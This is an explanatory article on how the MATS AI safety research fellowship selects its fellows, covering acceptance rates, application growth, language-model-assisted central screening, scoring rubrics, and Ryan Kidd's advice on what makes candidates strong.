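# Ryan Kidd on how MATS selects its fellows: applications, screening and acceptance rates

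## What MATS is and how many applicants it accepts

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It pairs newcomers, called fellows ("scholars" in older posts), with established researchers, called mentors, for about three months. Each intake is called a cohort. People apply to streams, each consisting of one mentor or a few who share a research agenda. Streams belong to broader tracks such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Strategy. Mentors have a large say in who gets in, so in practice people are applying to a handful of particular mentors.

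The MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 will spend twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS offers fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus a compute budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Fellows can apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply are accepted. MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, including researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

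Ryan Kidd joined the MATS pilot as a participant while working on a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland. The pilot had no open applications, and an introductory AI safety course nominated about five people. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd credited the founding to Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang and said that his own contribution was to scale what they had started. He lists himself as co-executive director from 2022 and chief executive from 2026. He and MATS also call him a co-founder, although he said in the interview that he did not co-found it. The title is probably explained by what he called a kind of refounding, when he and a colleague set MATS up as a separate nonprofit a couple of years later, after it had outgrown the organisation that sponsored it.

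Kidd has helped run MATS since its first open intake, so he knows the numbers firsthand. He also recruits for it, and the interview came out while applications for Summer 2026 were open. MATS was a sponsor of the podcast, though the host said the episode was not part of the sponsorship.

### The rates Kidd has given

MATS first took open applications in Summer 2022 and, by Kidd's account, accepted 33% of applicants. His next figure, about 15%, comes from a comment dated 25 January 2024 under Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024), an evaluation of another training program. In the same thread, Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, recalled a rate of around 3% for MATS in 2023.

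Neither man gave the denominator for his percentage, which matters at MATS because many people submit the initial form and never finish the rest. Kidd gave both rates for Summer 2025. MATS accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the initial form (the first-stage acceptance rate) and about 7% of those who finished every required stage (the completed-application acceptance rate). The second rate is about 1.6 times the first, a gap far too small to reconcile 3% with 15%, so either one of the men was wrong in 2024 or they had different cohorts in mind. Kidd ran the program and is the more reliable source, but his 15% is a round number without a denominator and shouldn't carry much weight in a trend line.

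In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the "last program" had accepted 4 to 5% of people who filled in the intake form and 6.5 to 7% of those who completed the next step, applying to particular mentors and streams. He didn't name the cohort. His figures nearly match those for Summer 2025, so he may have been repeating them, and it would be a mistake to count them as a second year of evidence.

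Kidd added that he would focus on the 7% figure, and that it was better than people think. For comparison, he put the rate for Anthropic's own fellowship at about 2%, from memory. His advice is self-interested but reasonable for people who know they will finish the application, because they should compare themselves with others who finished rather than with those who started and gave up. However, it applies only when applicants decide for themselves whether to finish, which stopped being the case in Summer 2026.

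Acceptance rates fell because applications grew faster than the number of places. In the interview, Kidd said applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, "depending upon how you slice it", and guessed that growth of about 1.5 times a year would continue. He compared this with an outside estimate that the number of people working in AI safety grows by about 25% a year. If both figures are right, demand for places in the field's best-known training program is growing much faster than the field can absorb people.

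The acceptance rate for mentors has also fallen, from 100% in Summer 2022 to 27% for Winter 2026. Kidd estimated that mentor applications, too, are growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year. He said MATS had just launched its first open round of mentor applications. An open round brings in people who would not have applied before, so the acceptance rate could fall further even if the standard stays the same.

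### What the application data add

A MATS (2026) analysis of fellow selection gives counts that can be compared with Kidd's percentages. The analysis, generated on 10 May 2026, has 31 parts and covers the five cohorts from Summer 2024 to Summer 2026. It draws on application records, mentors' evaluations of fellows and an alumni survey, and ends with recommendations for the Autumn 2026 intake. This suggests an internal MATS document, but it names no author and sits on a separate site from MATS's own. MATS's program team is responsible for selecting fellows and analysing impact, so it may have produced the analysis, but that is a guess. Nothing connects the analysis to Kidd personally.

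The tables are more trustworthy than the commentary around them. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one of the 31 parts, describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The same table shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then dropping to 8% in Summer 2026. That drop may not be real, because the categories for Summer 2026 add up to only 75%, leaving a quarter of the applicants with no recorded level.

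The pool sizes are as follows.

| Cohort | Season | "Completed applications" |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024-25 | 878 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Through Winter 2026, each winter cohort drew fewer applicants than the summer before it, so growth is best measured from summer to summer and from winter to winter. The pool grew by 23% from Summer 2024 to Summer 2025 and by 48% from one winter to the next. Kidd's growth factor of 1.4 to 1.7 fits the winters but is too high for the summers, at least for completed applications. He may have been counting initial forms.

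The number of completed applications then jumps to 2,210, two and a half times the 7.0 pool. Much of the increase probably comes from a change in what "completed" covers. Another part of the analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, starts its Summer 2026 count from 2,203 people who "applied", after removing seven duplicate entries. Adding those seven back gives exactly 2,210, so for that cohort a "completed application" means an initial form.

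For Summer 2025 it seems to mean something stricter. Seven per cent of 1,454 is about 100 people, which agrees with Kidd's remark that another program's intake of about 300 was roughly three times the size of MATS's. The 1,454 must then be the people who finished every stage. If 100 fellows were 4.3% of those who sent the initial form, about 2,300 people sent it in Summer 2025, give or take a couple of hundred because Kidd's percentages are rounded. That is slightly more than in Summer 2026, so the number of people who approached MATS seems to have hardly changed between the two summers.

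The increase since 7.0 is also smaller. No count of initial forms for that cohort was published with these tables, but if people finished at the same rate as in Summer 2025, the 878 completed applications came from about 1,400 forms. The pool would then have grown by roughly 60% in a year and a half instead of 150%.

Summer 2026 was also the first cohort in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before they went to any stream. MATS made 126 offers, and dividing that by the number of applicants at any stage gives the acceptance rate from that stage.

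| Group | People | Offers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the initial form | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 6.3% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 15.7% |
| Invited by at least one stream to a work test or interview, or ranked by one | 519 | 24.3% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 66.7% |

A person could truthfully describe the same cohort as accepting 5.7% or 15.7% of its applicants. The first of these is the one to set beside Kidd's 4.3% for Summer 2025, and it is higher. On the only measure that stayed roughly constant, then, MATS became slightly easier to get into between the two summers, because the number of places went up while the number of forms did not. (An offer is not quite an acceptance, since some people decline and others come off the waitlist, but the difference is unlikely to account for the whole change.)

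The 15.7%, however, has no counterpart in earlier cohorts. It isn't comparable to Kidd's 7%, although both describe people who got as far as applying to mentors. In 2025 people reached that stage largely by persevering, whereas in 2026 MATS selected them through a central review, which removed 1,187 of the 1,991 who had passed the first screen. Kidd's advice to look at the completed-application rate therefore no longer works well for new applicants. They can't choose to be among the 804 who got through, so the better starting estimate is 5.7%, adjusted for what they know about their own record.

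Acceptance rates also differ by track, although the data allow only a rough comparison. Of the 1,683 people who ticked the Empirical track, 107 received offers, or 6.4%. The rate was 5.4% for Technical Governance, 5.2% for Theory, 3.8% for Policy & Strategy and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure. Applicants could tick several tracks, and the table counts an offer under every track its recipient ticked, so someone who ticked both Theory and Empirical and joined an Empirical stream counts toward both rates. The true rate for Theory streams could therefore be much lower than 5.2%.

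The analysis ends with the Summer 2026 cohort and predicts that the Autumn 2026 applicant pool will be at least as large. The call for Winter 2027 applications includes alumni numbers, stipends and job outcomes, but no applicant count or acceptance rate.

### Urgency and rejection

About 2,077 people applied to MATS in Summer 2026 and got no offer. Many had presumably read that AI safety urgently needs more people, and the mismatch has drawn complaints.

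*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a recruiting appeal for Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder, drew sharp criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that organisations plead for people, thousands of very smart ones put effort into applying, and the organisations then say, "Oh no, not any of you guys". He said this was the main reason he had stopped urging friends to respond to such posts. A pseudonymous commenter made the same complaint about fellowships, asking why organisations encourage doubtful readers to apply when they will never seriously consider them. These comments weren't aimed at Kidd or MATS in particular, but MATS advertises that it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", and it rejects about 94% of applicants.

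lukeprog defended Coefficient Giving by saying that it hires nobody below a fixed bar, partly because managers' time is scarce. Kidd gave a similar account of the wider job market in his interview: employers tell him that they have the money and the need, and can't find people good enough to justify the extra management. On this view urgency and rejection are compatible. A field can be desperate for one kind of person and have far too many applicants of another kind.

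Kidd himself has weakened the simple version of that argument. In a January 2024 comment, he wrote that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety research experience, who can't find better options. The Summer 2026 counts give this some support. Sixty-three people ended up on the waitlist, half as many as received offers. At least one stream had ranked each of them, and a place on a mentor's ranked list is fairly strong evidence of proficiency. Another 330 got as far as an invitation to a work test or interview, which is weak evidence.

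If MATS is turning away good applicants, it matters what limits the number of places. In 2024, Kidd said the limit was training and mentorship, not money. This is plausible, since each fellow needs a supervisor. But MATS now also declines nearly three quarters of the people who offer to mentor, so it is short of mentors who meet its standard, and a critic could fairly ask whether that standard is right. In these exchanges, Kidd has not argued that a fellow would do worse with a mentor who narrowly missed the standard than with no place at all.

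In replies on the forum, Kidd called it "deeply unfortunate" if rejection puts people off the field, and maintained that the stakes justify the calls for urgency. He said rejection hurts more in AI safety than elsewhere because there are fewer alternatives. Someone whom Harvard or Google turns down can go to another good university or technology company, but AI safety, by his estimate, employs only 2,000 to 4,000 people full time. He said the best course for many rejected applicants is a computer science doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which is hard to hear for anyone who thinks, as he does, that human-level AI is near.

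That may be a little too bleak about training, if not about jobs. In the interview, Kidd listed half a dozen other research programs and urged people to apply to those too. He also suggested treating the application as a learning experience, since a stream that sets a ten-hour research task leaves the applicant with a project to show. This does little for applicants who were rejected earlier, after only filling in a form.

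Kidd's practical suggestions were to publish application statistics or to send rejected applicants tailored advice, though he thought the second "really expensive". MATS has since partly adopted the second. The forum post *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collects rejection letters from about 20 organisations and names MATS as one of the five best. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one applicant who reached the third stage in Summer 2026 received long, personal feedback on their work test. A language model wrote much of it, which presumably lowered the cost. Only 804 people reached that stage, and the other 1,399 were eliminated before any mentor had seen their application.

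The stage counts of May 2026 are the sort of statistics Kidd had in mind. An applicant who saw them would learn that the central review removes more people than any other step, and that someone who passes it has about a one in six chance of being accepted. The call for applications leaves these counts out, so applicants would have to find them on an unsigned site.

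## How applicants are screened, from mentors' questions to central review

MATS first opened applications to the public for its Summer 2022 cohort. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the announcement for that cohort, MATS asked each mentor for questions that would be enough to identify people they'd be happy to supervise. (SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ran the program at the time.) Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. The organisers, including Kidd, thought mentors' time was their scarcest resource, and wrote that they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant".

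*My SERI MATS Application*, published by someone MATS accepted, includes the questions and the applicant's answers. Alex Gray, one of the mentors, asked applicants to pick a risk that future language models might pose, explain how to demonstrate it in a model as weak as GPT-2, design a benchmark for it, and say how they would spend $10,000 on useful data. Leo Gao asked about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when a human observer would believe something else. Applicants had to explain why penalising models for resembling ones that merely predict what a human would say doesn't work. A third set of questions concerned several classifiers that can tell two groups of images apart, such as huskies and lions. Applicants had about 500 words to define a new classifier that relies on different features, and another 500 to explain how to train it.

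These are small research problems, and the third set came with a note that it might have no standard solution. The applicant wrote the answers in one pass, close to the deadline, and later crossed out parts of them. The applicant was accepted, so polish can't have been essential, but one acceptance is little evidence of how mentors marked the answers.

Admission was also provisional in 2022. New fellows read about their mentor's field for four weeks, then spent two weeks on a trial project with the mentor, and only those who did well went on to Berkeley.

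The Winter 2022 announcement said that the selection questions were "potentially hard" and that one strong application could be worth more than several moderate ones. In Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar's stream, one of the available problems was to solve AI alignment under some simplifying assumptions.

By Winter 2023-24 MATS had 429 applicants for 63 places, very probably the source of Kidd's 15% acceptance rate. Testing programming ability was burdensome for mentors to do themselves, so MATS paid for CodeSignal, a standardised coding test suggested by the mentor Ethan Perez. The budget covered only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. As an early step towards central screening, MATS planned to test many more people for software engineering in the next round, before mentors reviewed them.

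The Summer 2024 program had 40 mentors. Applicants filled in a short form and, weeks later, received the mentors' questions in three waves. Some mentors followed up with more questions or a coding test, and many held interviews, usually of 15 to 30 minutes. Mentors then ranked the people they wanted, and MATS worked down the rankings until it had filled the places.

One applicant logged 31 hours on this process, received twelve interview invitations and five offers, and then turned MATS down for another opportunity. The result was unusually good, and the applicant already had AI safety research on their résumé. They answered written questions for 13 mentors, three of whom invited them to an interview. Most of the invitations came from mentors they had written nothing for at that stage. The interviews were mainly about research ideas, and mentors showed most interest in two earlier AI safety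 projects. For someone with that record, the written answers seem to have mattered less than they did in 2022. Kidd commented on a draft of the account, so he presumably thought it broadly accurate.

### Kidd's case for realistic tests

In January 2026, Kidd described selection to The Cognitive Revolution as "something like a service to mentors". Mentors who don't want CV review or coding scores can give MATS a problem for applicants to work on. MATS then hires contractors or builds an automated process for the first round of marking. Kidd said these problems were in some ways MATS's favourite kind of evaluation because they come closest to the research fellows will do.

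Kidd's example was Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Kidd said Nanda tells applicants to take ten hours, use AI or anything else they like, and come back with something interesting. Nanda's own instructions for Winter 2026 asked for about 12 hours of work, with a maximum of 20, plus up to two more for a summary. He strongly recommended using language models because he wanted to see how well people would do research with the tools they'd have in practice.

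Nanda then put about 32 people through a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week project in pairs, and chose about eight of them for the main program. His stream has kept something like the 2022 trial project, which MATS no longer generally requires.

The main argument for a work test like this is that it shows what applicants can do now, even if they have had few chances to build a CV. Nanda reported that five of his eight fellows in Summer 2025 had little experience of interpretability before they applied. We can't know whether a CV review would have rejected them, but it would have given reviewers less evidence of their ability.

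Kidd acknowledged that such tests are harder to run in some other streams, which have to rely on proxies that are "perhaps less specific than ideal". He thought these proxies were no worse than what the rest of the industry uses. This defence is fair but limited, because he also thinks a better test exists.

He also called it unfortunate that there is no easy way to find the best people without taking up a lot of their time, though he thought AI companies' hiring processes were much more demanding. If everyone who applied for Summer 2026 had done a 12-hour task, they would have spent about 26,000 hours on it, or roughly 13 years of full-time work, and someone would have had to mark the results.

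AI makes proxies harder to use. Kidd said that the CodeSignal tests detect AI use and that MATS was considering tests that allow it, though these are harder to design and check. In the meantime, an applicant to several streams might have to code without AI for one mentor even if another mentor encourages using it.

### Central review in Summer 2026

In the interview, Kidd mentioned CV review and coding tests but no central score, although applications for Summer 2026 were already open. The details of that cohort's process come from the unsigned MATS analysis of May 2026.

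In Winter 2024-25 and Summer 2025, each stream reviewed its own applicants, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. MATS added some central review for Winter 2026. Applicants submitted one form for all streams and then applied to each stream separately, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. Central reviewers looked at research independence, publications, technical ability and motivation. In Summer 2026, central reviewers screened applicants first and decided which ones most mentors would see.

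| Step | Basis for the decision | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | A language model's check against a minimum standard | 212 | 1,991 |
| Central review | Scores that a language model gave using a rubric | 1,187 | 804 |
| Stream review | Mentors' rankings, often after work tests or interviews | 615 | 189 |
| Offers | Mentors' rankings and available places | 63 (waitlisted) | 126 |

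The count of 804 may be too low. It is based on the furthest stage MATS recorded for each person, but *Stream–applicant matching*, another part of the same MATS analysis, counts 1,059 people at the stream stage. MATS hasn't explained the difference. If the higher count is right, central review removed about 930 people, and one in eight of those who passed it received an offer, rather than one in six.

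The obvious reason for the change is the number of applications. Even after central review, the records in MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* include 9,143 applications to 46 streams, or about 200 per stream. Lee Sharkey's stream had 396 and ranked five people, while Richard Ngo's had 80 and ranked 13. Without central review, the popular streams would have had far more applications to read.

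The language model that did the first screen also rated each applicant against a description of a stream's work, on a four-point scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors saw these ratings but made their own rankings. Among applications that reached a stream, the rating was some form of "advance" 91% of the time and "strong reject" only twice, so the ratings can't have saved mentors much reading.

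Some applicants with low central scores still reached a stream. In the lowest-scoring fifth of Empirical applicants, 16% did, compared with nearly everyone in the top fifth. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts 14 people who reached streams because their CodeSignal scores were in the top 10%, and 133 whom MATS added because they were recommended for particular streams. People who applied to several tracks may also have got through on a different one.

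Nanda selects trainees through a separate process. Of 23 trainees he had taken on who were also in the main applicant pool, 14 failed central review, yet at least one stream ranked eight of those 14. Some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own, in which case they show only that he disagreed with the rubric's results. Using the rubric would have excluded most of these trainees, whom Nanda chose through the kind of test Kidd prefers.

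Central review is not entirely "a service to mentors". It saves mentors a great deal of reading, and they still make the final choice. But a mentor with unusual tastes, who would have written the first test in 2022, now chooses mainly from applicants who did well by a general standard.

### How the Empirical score worked

The composite score for the Empirical track had three parts:

Composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

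Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance was 1.0 for applicants whose experience directly matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. MATS writes in *Are the composite weights right?* that it chose the weights "by judgment, not by fitting to data", and then tests them.

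Suppose an applicant scores 80 out of 100 for research skills, 70 for machine-learning engineering, 60 for software engineering, 50 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. (Real composite scores ran from 0 to 4, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, but the arithmetic is the same.) The technical execution score, which combines the two engineering scores and mathematics, is 35 + 18 + 10 = 63. If the applicant has directly relevant experience, the composite is 40 for research, 22.05 for technical execution and 10.5 for soft skills, or 72.55 in total. With adjacent experience, the research part falls to 34 and the total to 66.55.

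With distant experience, the total falls by 16 points to 56.55. Perfect marks in all three technical areas would recover only 12.95 of those points. The formula therefore disadvantaged people moving from another field, however good their research there had been. An open-ended task like Nanda's gives them a chance to show that their skills carry over.

The relevance multiplier also had a practical problem: it depended on which streams an applicant wanted, but applicants made their final choice after central review. On most tracks, naming streams on the first form was optional, and about 10% of the applicants on those tracks who reached the stream stage had named none. MATS doesn't explain how it judged relevance for them.

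Policy & Strategy and Technical Governance had a different rubric, which replaced technical execution with analytical communication and used two relevance multipliers, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*.

Many Empirical streams also used a shared work test, described in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. The 393 people who took it evaluated an invented research direction involving nanobots. Graders sorted them into four levels from "exceeds expectations" to "below expectations", and put another 24 in a "cheated" category for misusing AI. The test is closer to research than a coding test is, and takes much less work to run than a project of the applicant's own choosing. But it measures how people assess someone else's idea, while Nanda's task also requires them to find one and carry it out.

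### Autumn 2026 and Winter 2027

The process changed again for Autumn 2026. One person who got in had published research in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine-learning experience on their résumé. The first form took them about two hours. A week later, MATS gave them about a week to take two tests and complete all their stream applications.

Each test took around an hour and a half. In the research taste test, which again used a fictional scenario, applicants proposed hypotheses and set priorities for following them up. In the coding test, they were given an AI assistant and wrote evaluations of a language model's output. Kidd had said in January that MATS was considering tests that allow AI, and by the summer it was using one. The applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant poor, and scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the scores people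 were reporting online.

They applied to nine streams, answering 14 questions in about 4,500 words, and eight of the nine rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview in which they presented a paper they had received the day before. They got the impression that they were interviewed mainly because of their written answer.

The applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole application, including 20 to 25 on the stream questions, and thought 24 hours would have been enough with fewer streams and better preparation. The Summer 2024 applicant spent a similar total, 31 hours, mostly on interviews. Two successful applicants are too few to establish an average, but their totals don't suggest that central review has shortened the process for those who get in. It helps the applicants it rejects early, who spend a couple of hours applying instead of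 a week of evenings.

For Winter 2027, MATS changed the order of the steps. The first form asked for the applicant's background, two references, two answers of 200 to 600 words and, for some tracks, answers to up to three further questions. It also included a new 20-minute reasoning test covering numbers, probability and spatial problems.

Empirical applicants who passed this stage then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and only those who did well enough could apply to streams. Testing applicants before they apply to streams removes one of the worst features of the Autumn 2026 process, in which people could spend 20 hours writing to mentors in the same week as the tests. But the coding assessment now takes three to five hours, up from about an hour and a half. Applicants to the other six tracks skipped the assessments and went straight to choosing streams.

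Each stream still asks its own questions, which usually call for short answers but sometimes for a research proposal. Mentors read the applications, hold interviews or set work tests if they wish, and rank the people they want. Applicants rank streams too, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer and from whom. It hasn't published the exact matching rule.

Applicants also ranked streams in Summer 2026. Of the 108 people who accepted offers, 40 joined their first choice and another 26 joined their second or third. Eighteen joined a stream they hadn't ranked, in many cases because they hadn't submitted a ranking.

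## What Kidd says distinguishes strong candidates

In April 2022, Kidd and two colleagues described MATS's ideal applicant in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. This person had done technical research in a field such as machine learning, physics or neuroscience, and strongly wanted a career in alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. They also knew as much about alignment as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

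Six months later, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) asked for slightly more in *SERI MATS Program*. They now wanted research experience "ideally at a postgraduate level" and motivation "particularly on longtermist grounds", meaning concern for the very long-term future. They also encouraged people who fell short of this to apply, because several earlier fellows hadn't expected to get in. By spring 2023, Kidd had replaced the longtermist wording with a wish to reduce global catastrophic risk, which people who care mainly about those alive today can share.

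In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "costly signals" matter most, meaning evidence that is hard to produce without real ability. His examples were good research, a finished product and a strong reference from an important person. He said applicants to empirical streams should also be able to code without AI help "at least for the time being", though applicants could use AI on the Autumn 2026 test.

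He also told applicants to learn the basics of AI safety. Not knowing what deceptive alignment is (a model behaving well in training to hide other goals) could be "really bad" for someone applying to Ethan Perez or Buck Shlegeris, though it probably matters less in an interpretability stream.

Both lists include prior research. The main changes in 2026 are that Kidd adds having someone vouch for the applicant and leaves out motivation. In its guide for applicants, MATS still puts motivation first, ahead of track records and references, and says it wants people committed to reducing catastrophic risk, "not just a general career in AI". Kidd's list and the guide don't necessarily conflict, because he was explaining how to stand out, and nearly everyone who applies can say they are motivated.

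Kidd said selection doesn't emphasise breadth of knowledge much, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it. He called this "maybe a weakness" if MATS doesn't then help fellows build it. Fellows without it can start a project and realise that they don't know where the gaps in the field are, how their work fits in or how to get funding afterwards. He recommended gaining a shallow but broad grasp of the literature through an occasional deep dive rather than constantly checking for new papers.

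Kidd's remedy for current fellows who lack breadth is seminars and contact between streams, but the fellows who most need breadth may not get it this way. By 2024, MATS had found that fellows disliked compulsory seminars and readings, and that attendance at optional ones fell as research took up more of their time.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

Kidd sorts safety researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research. Iterators, of whom Perez is the standard example, advance existing lines by running experiments quickly and choosing the next one well. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

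The types come from *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones, Kidd and colleagues, 2024), a MATS report based on 31 interviews lasting 30 minutes to two hours. Kidd later described the interviewees as leaders and hiring managers from every safety organisation he could find that was hiring. The report lists a broader group, including funders, social scientists and policy experts, so the 31 interviews don't necessarily cover 31 organisations. Hiring needs varied with the type of employer.

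| Where people work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted to hire connectors, although many aspiring ones were applying to MATS. As Kidd put it in 2026, "everyone wants to be an ideas guy". Most small organisations already had a connector, their founder.

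MATS concluded that it should favour iterators, who are also the easiest to spot. yams and colleagues thought that, of two postdocs who had spent equally long in academia, the one with substantially more papers of similar quality was the better iterator. Recognising a connector took weeks of conversation with several experts. Applicants whose main strength is original ideas are at a disadvantage because employers want fewer such people and an application form is a poor way to find them.

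One reader objected that asking organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is a good one because the interviews measured demand from existing employers, and a connector's greatest contribution may be to start a new one. A report co-author replied that they had deliberately said little about founders. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's interpretability team considered managers its most important hire at the time. The co-author answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a field can urgently need managers and still need far fewer of them than iterators.

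Kidd said in January 2026 that most employers still wanted iterators, but that amplifiers would probably be most in demand within a year or two. AI coding tools lower the technical skill a researcher needs, and he expects AI agents to take over more of the work. The scarce skill would then be managing people and AI systems, and Kidd says iterators who don't develop it will be "left in the lurch".

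The argument is plausible, though Kidd said it rested on his own predictions about AI progress, and he identifies somewhat with the amplifier type. It is also somewhat at odds with his advice to applicants, because a paper, a product and a researcher's reference are good evidence that someone is an iterator but much weaker evidence that they can run a team. Soft skills also counted for little in the Empirical track's composite score. In February, Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, that relatively few MATS alumni had gone into amplifier roles.

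He also told Haimes that MATS picks the best people, rather than those it could improve the most. It wants people it can move fastest into leading research or building up the field. The 2024 report similarly argues that in a ten-week research phase, choosing people who are "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch. On this view, a strong candidate mainly needs a supervisor and contacts. The 2022 announcement made a related point, that many potential researchers lacked a network, peers or financial security rather than talent.

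### Degrees and age

Kidd has written that he doesn't believe a PhD is necessary for AI safety research. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, that about 20% have no bachelor's degree and that about 15% already have a doctorate. Fellows have ranged in age from 18 to somewhere between 55 and 60.

The applicant data appear to support him. At least a fifth of applicants had doctorates in each of the four cohorts before Summer 2026, so if only 15% of fellows did, applicants with doctorates were accepted at a lower rate than those without. But the applicant figures may include people who were still working on a doctorate, which would exaggerate the difference.

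Kidd values the research experience that a doctorate usually involves. He said fellows with research experience do much better on average, and that staying in academia to get a PhD is a strong option for many people. In his 2023 comment, he said about 10% of fellows were postdocs and that he wanted more of them. He also thought younger applicants had an advantage because they have often spent more time with the latest AI tools.

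In a recruiting post, MATS (2026) likewise describes no single profile and calls machine-learning experience "helpful but not required", since many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. That is a fair description of MATS as a whole, but it is less reassuring for applicants to the Empirical track, because that track's composite score rewarded machine-learning engineering more than any other technical skill.

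### The advice and the application data

Kidd's advice about references does well as a guide to getting in. In Summer 2026, at least one stream ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, against 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. For academic referees in AI or machine learning, the rates were 11.3% with one and 7.1% without. Referees from industries outside AI went with a lower rate, 4.4% against 9.2%. (MATS's commentary says government referees did too, but in its table applicants who had one were ahead, 12.2% to 8.3%.)

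These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reference. Someone with a referee at a safety organisation has probably worked with that referee, and might have looked strong without the letter. Mentors could read the references, though, so a good one may also have helped directly. Such a reference wasn't required, since 140 of the 189 people whom streams ranked had no referee from a safety organisation.

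References less clearly identify fellows who will do well once they arrive. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from Winter 2026, the only cohort with data on both referees and mentor evaluations. Mentors rated the 32 fellows with a safety-organisation referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the other 54 fellows 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with complete review scores, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee added nothing to the predictions from those scores.

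Fellows with an academic referee in AI did slightly worse than the rest, at 7.18 against 7.67. This is no reason to avoid asking professors for references, because all of these fellows had already passed selection, and those without a well-placed referee had probably impressed mentors in some other way.

The importance of publications is harder to judge. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the strongest single predictor of whether fellows from Summer 2025 and Winter 2026 went on to publish. But the Summer 2025 sample has only 21 people, apparently those who didn't stay for an extension, and only 13 of the 87 in the Winter 2026 sample had published anything by then. MATS also tested its predictions on the same fellows it had used to fit them, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.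 The result suggests that people who have published keep publishing, but it doesn't show that a paper gets an applicant accepted or that mentors rate published fellows more highly.

Even combined, these signals fall far short of predicting how well a fellow will do. Everything MATS could measure on the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three successive cohorts, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Those figures are probably too high, because each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows.

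Kidd also advises people to do other programs first, such as SPAR, which offers part-time remote research, or ARENA, a technical boot camp. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* might seem to count against this advice. In comparisons between an applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had ticked more kinds of AI safety involvement only 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

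But the form counted categories, such as courses and research programs, not what applicants did in them. An applicant who skimmed one course could score the same as one who wrote a paper in a research program. The data are therefore evidence against collecting programs for their own sake, but they don't test Kidd's suggestion to get experience in the kind of research the applicant wants to do at MATS.

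Another question on the same form better predicted which applicants streams would rank. Applicants put AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own reference list. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The gap may reflect knowledge of the basics, as Kidd would hope, or simply agreement with MATS.

People who had applied before did much better than first-timers. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. About 49% of returning applicants reached the streams as Empirical candidates, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Among those who got there, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.8. Mentors therefore favoured returning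 applicants at least as strongly as the central process did, although the two groups had nearly the same average composite score by then. This seems inconsistent with MATS's explanation, which attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages and says that streams don't see the two groups very differently.

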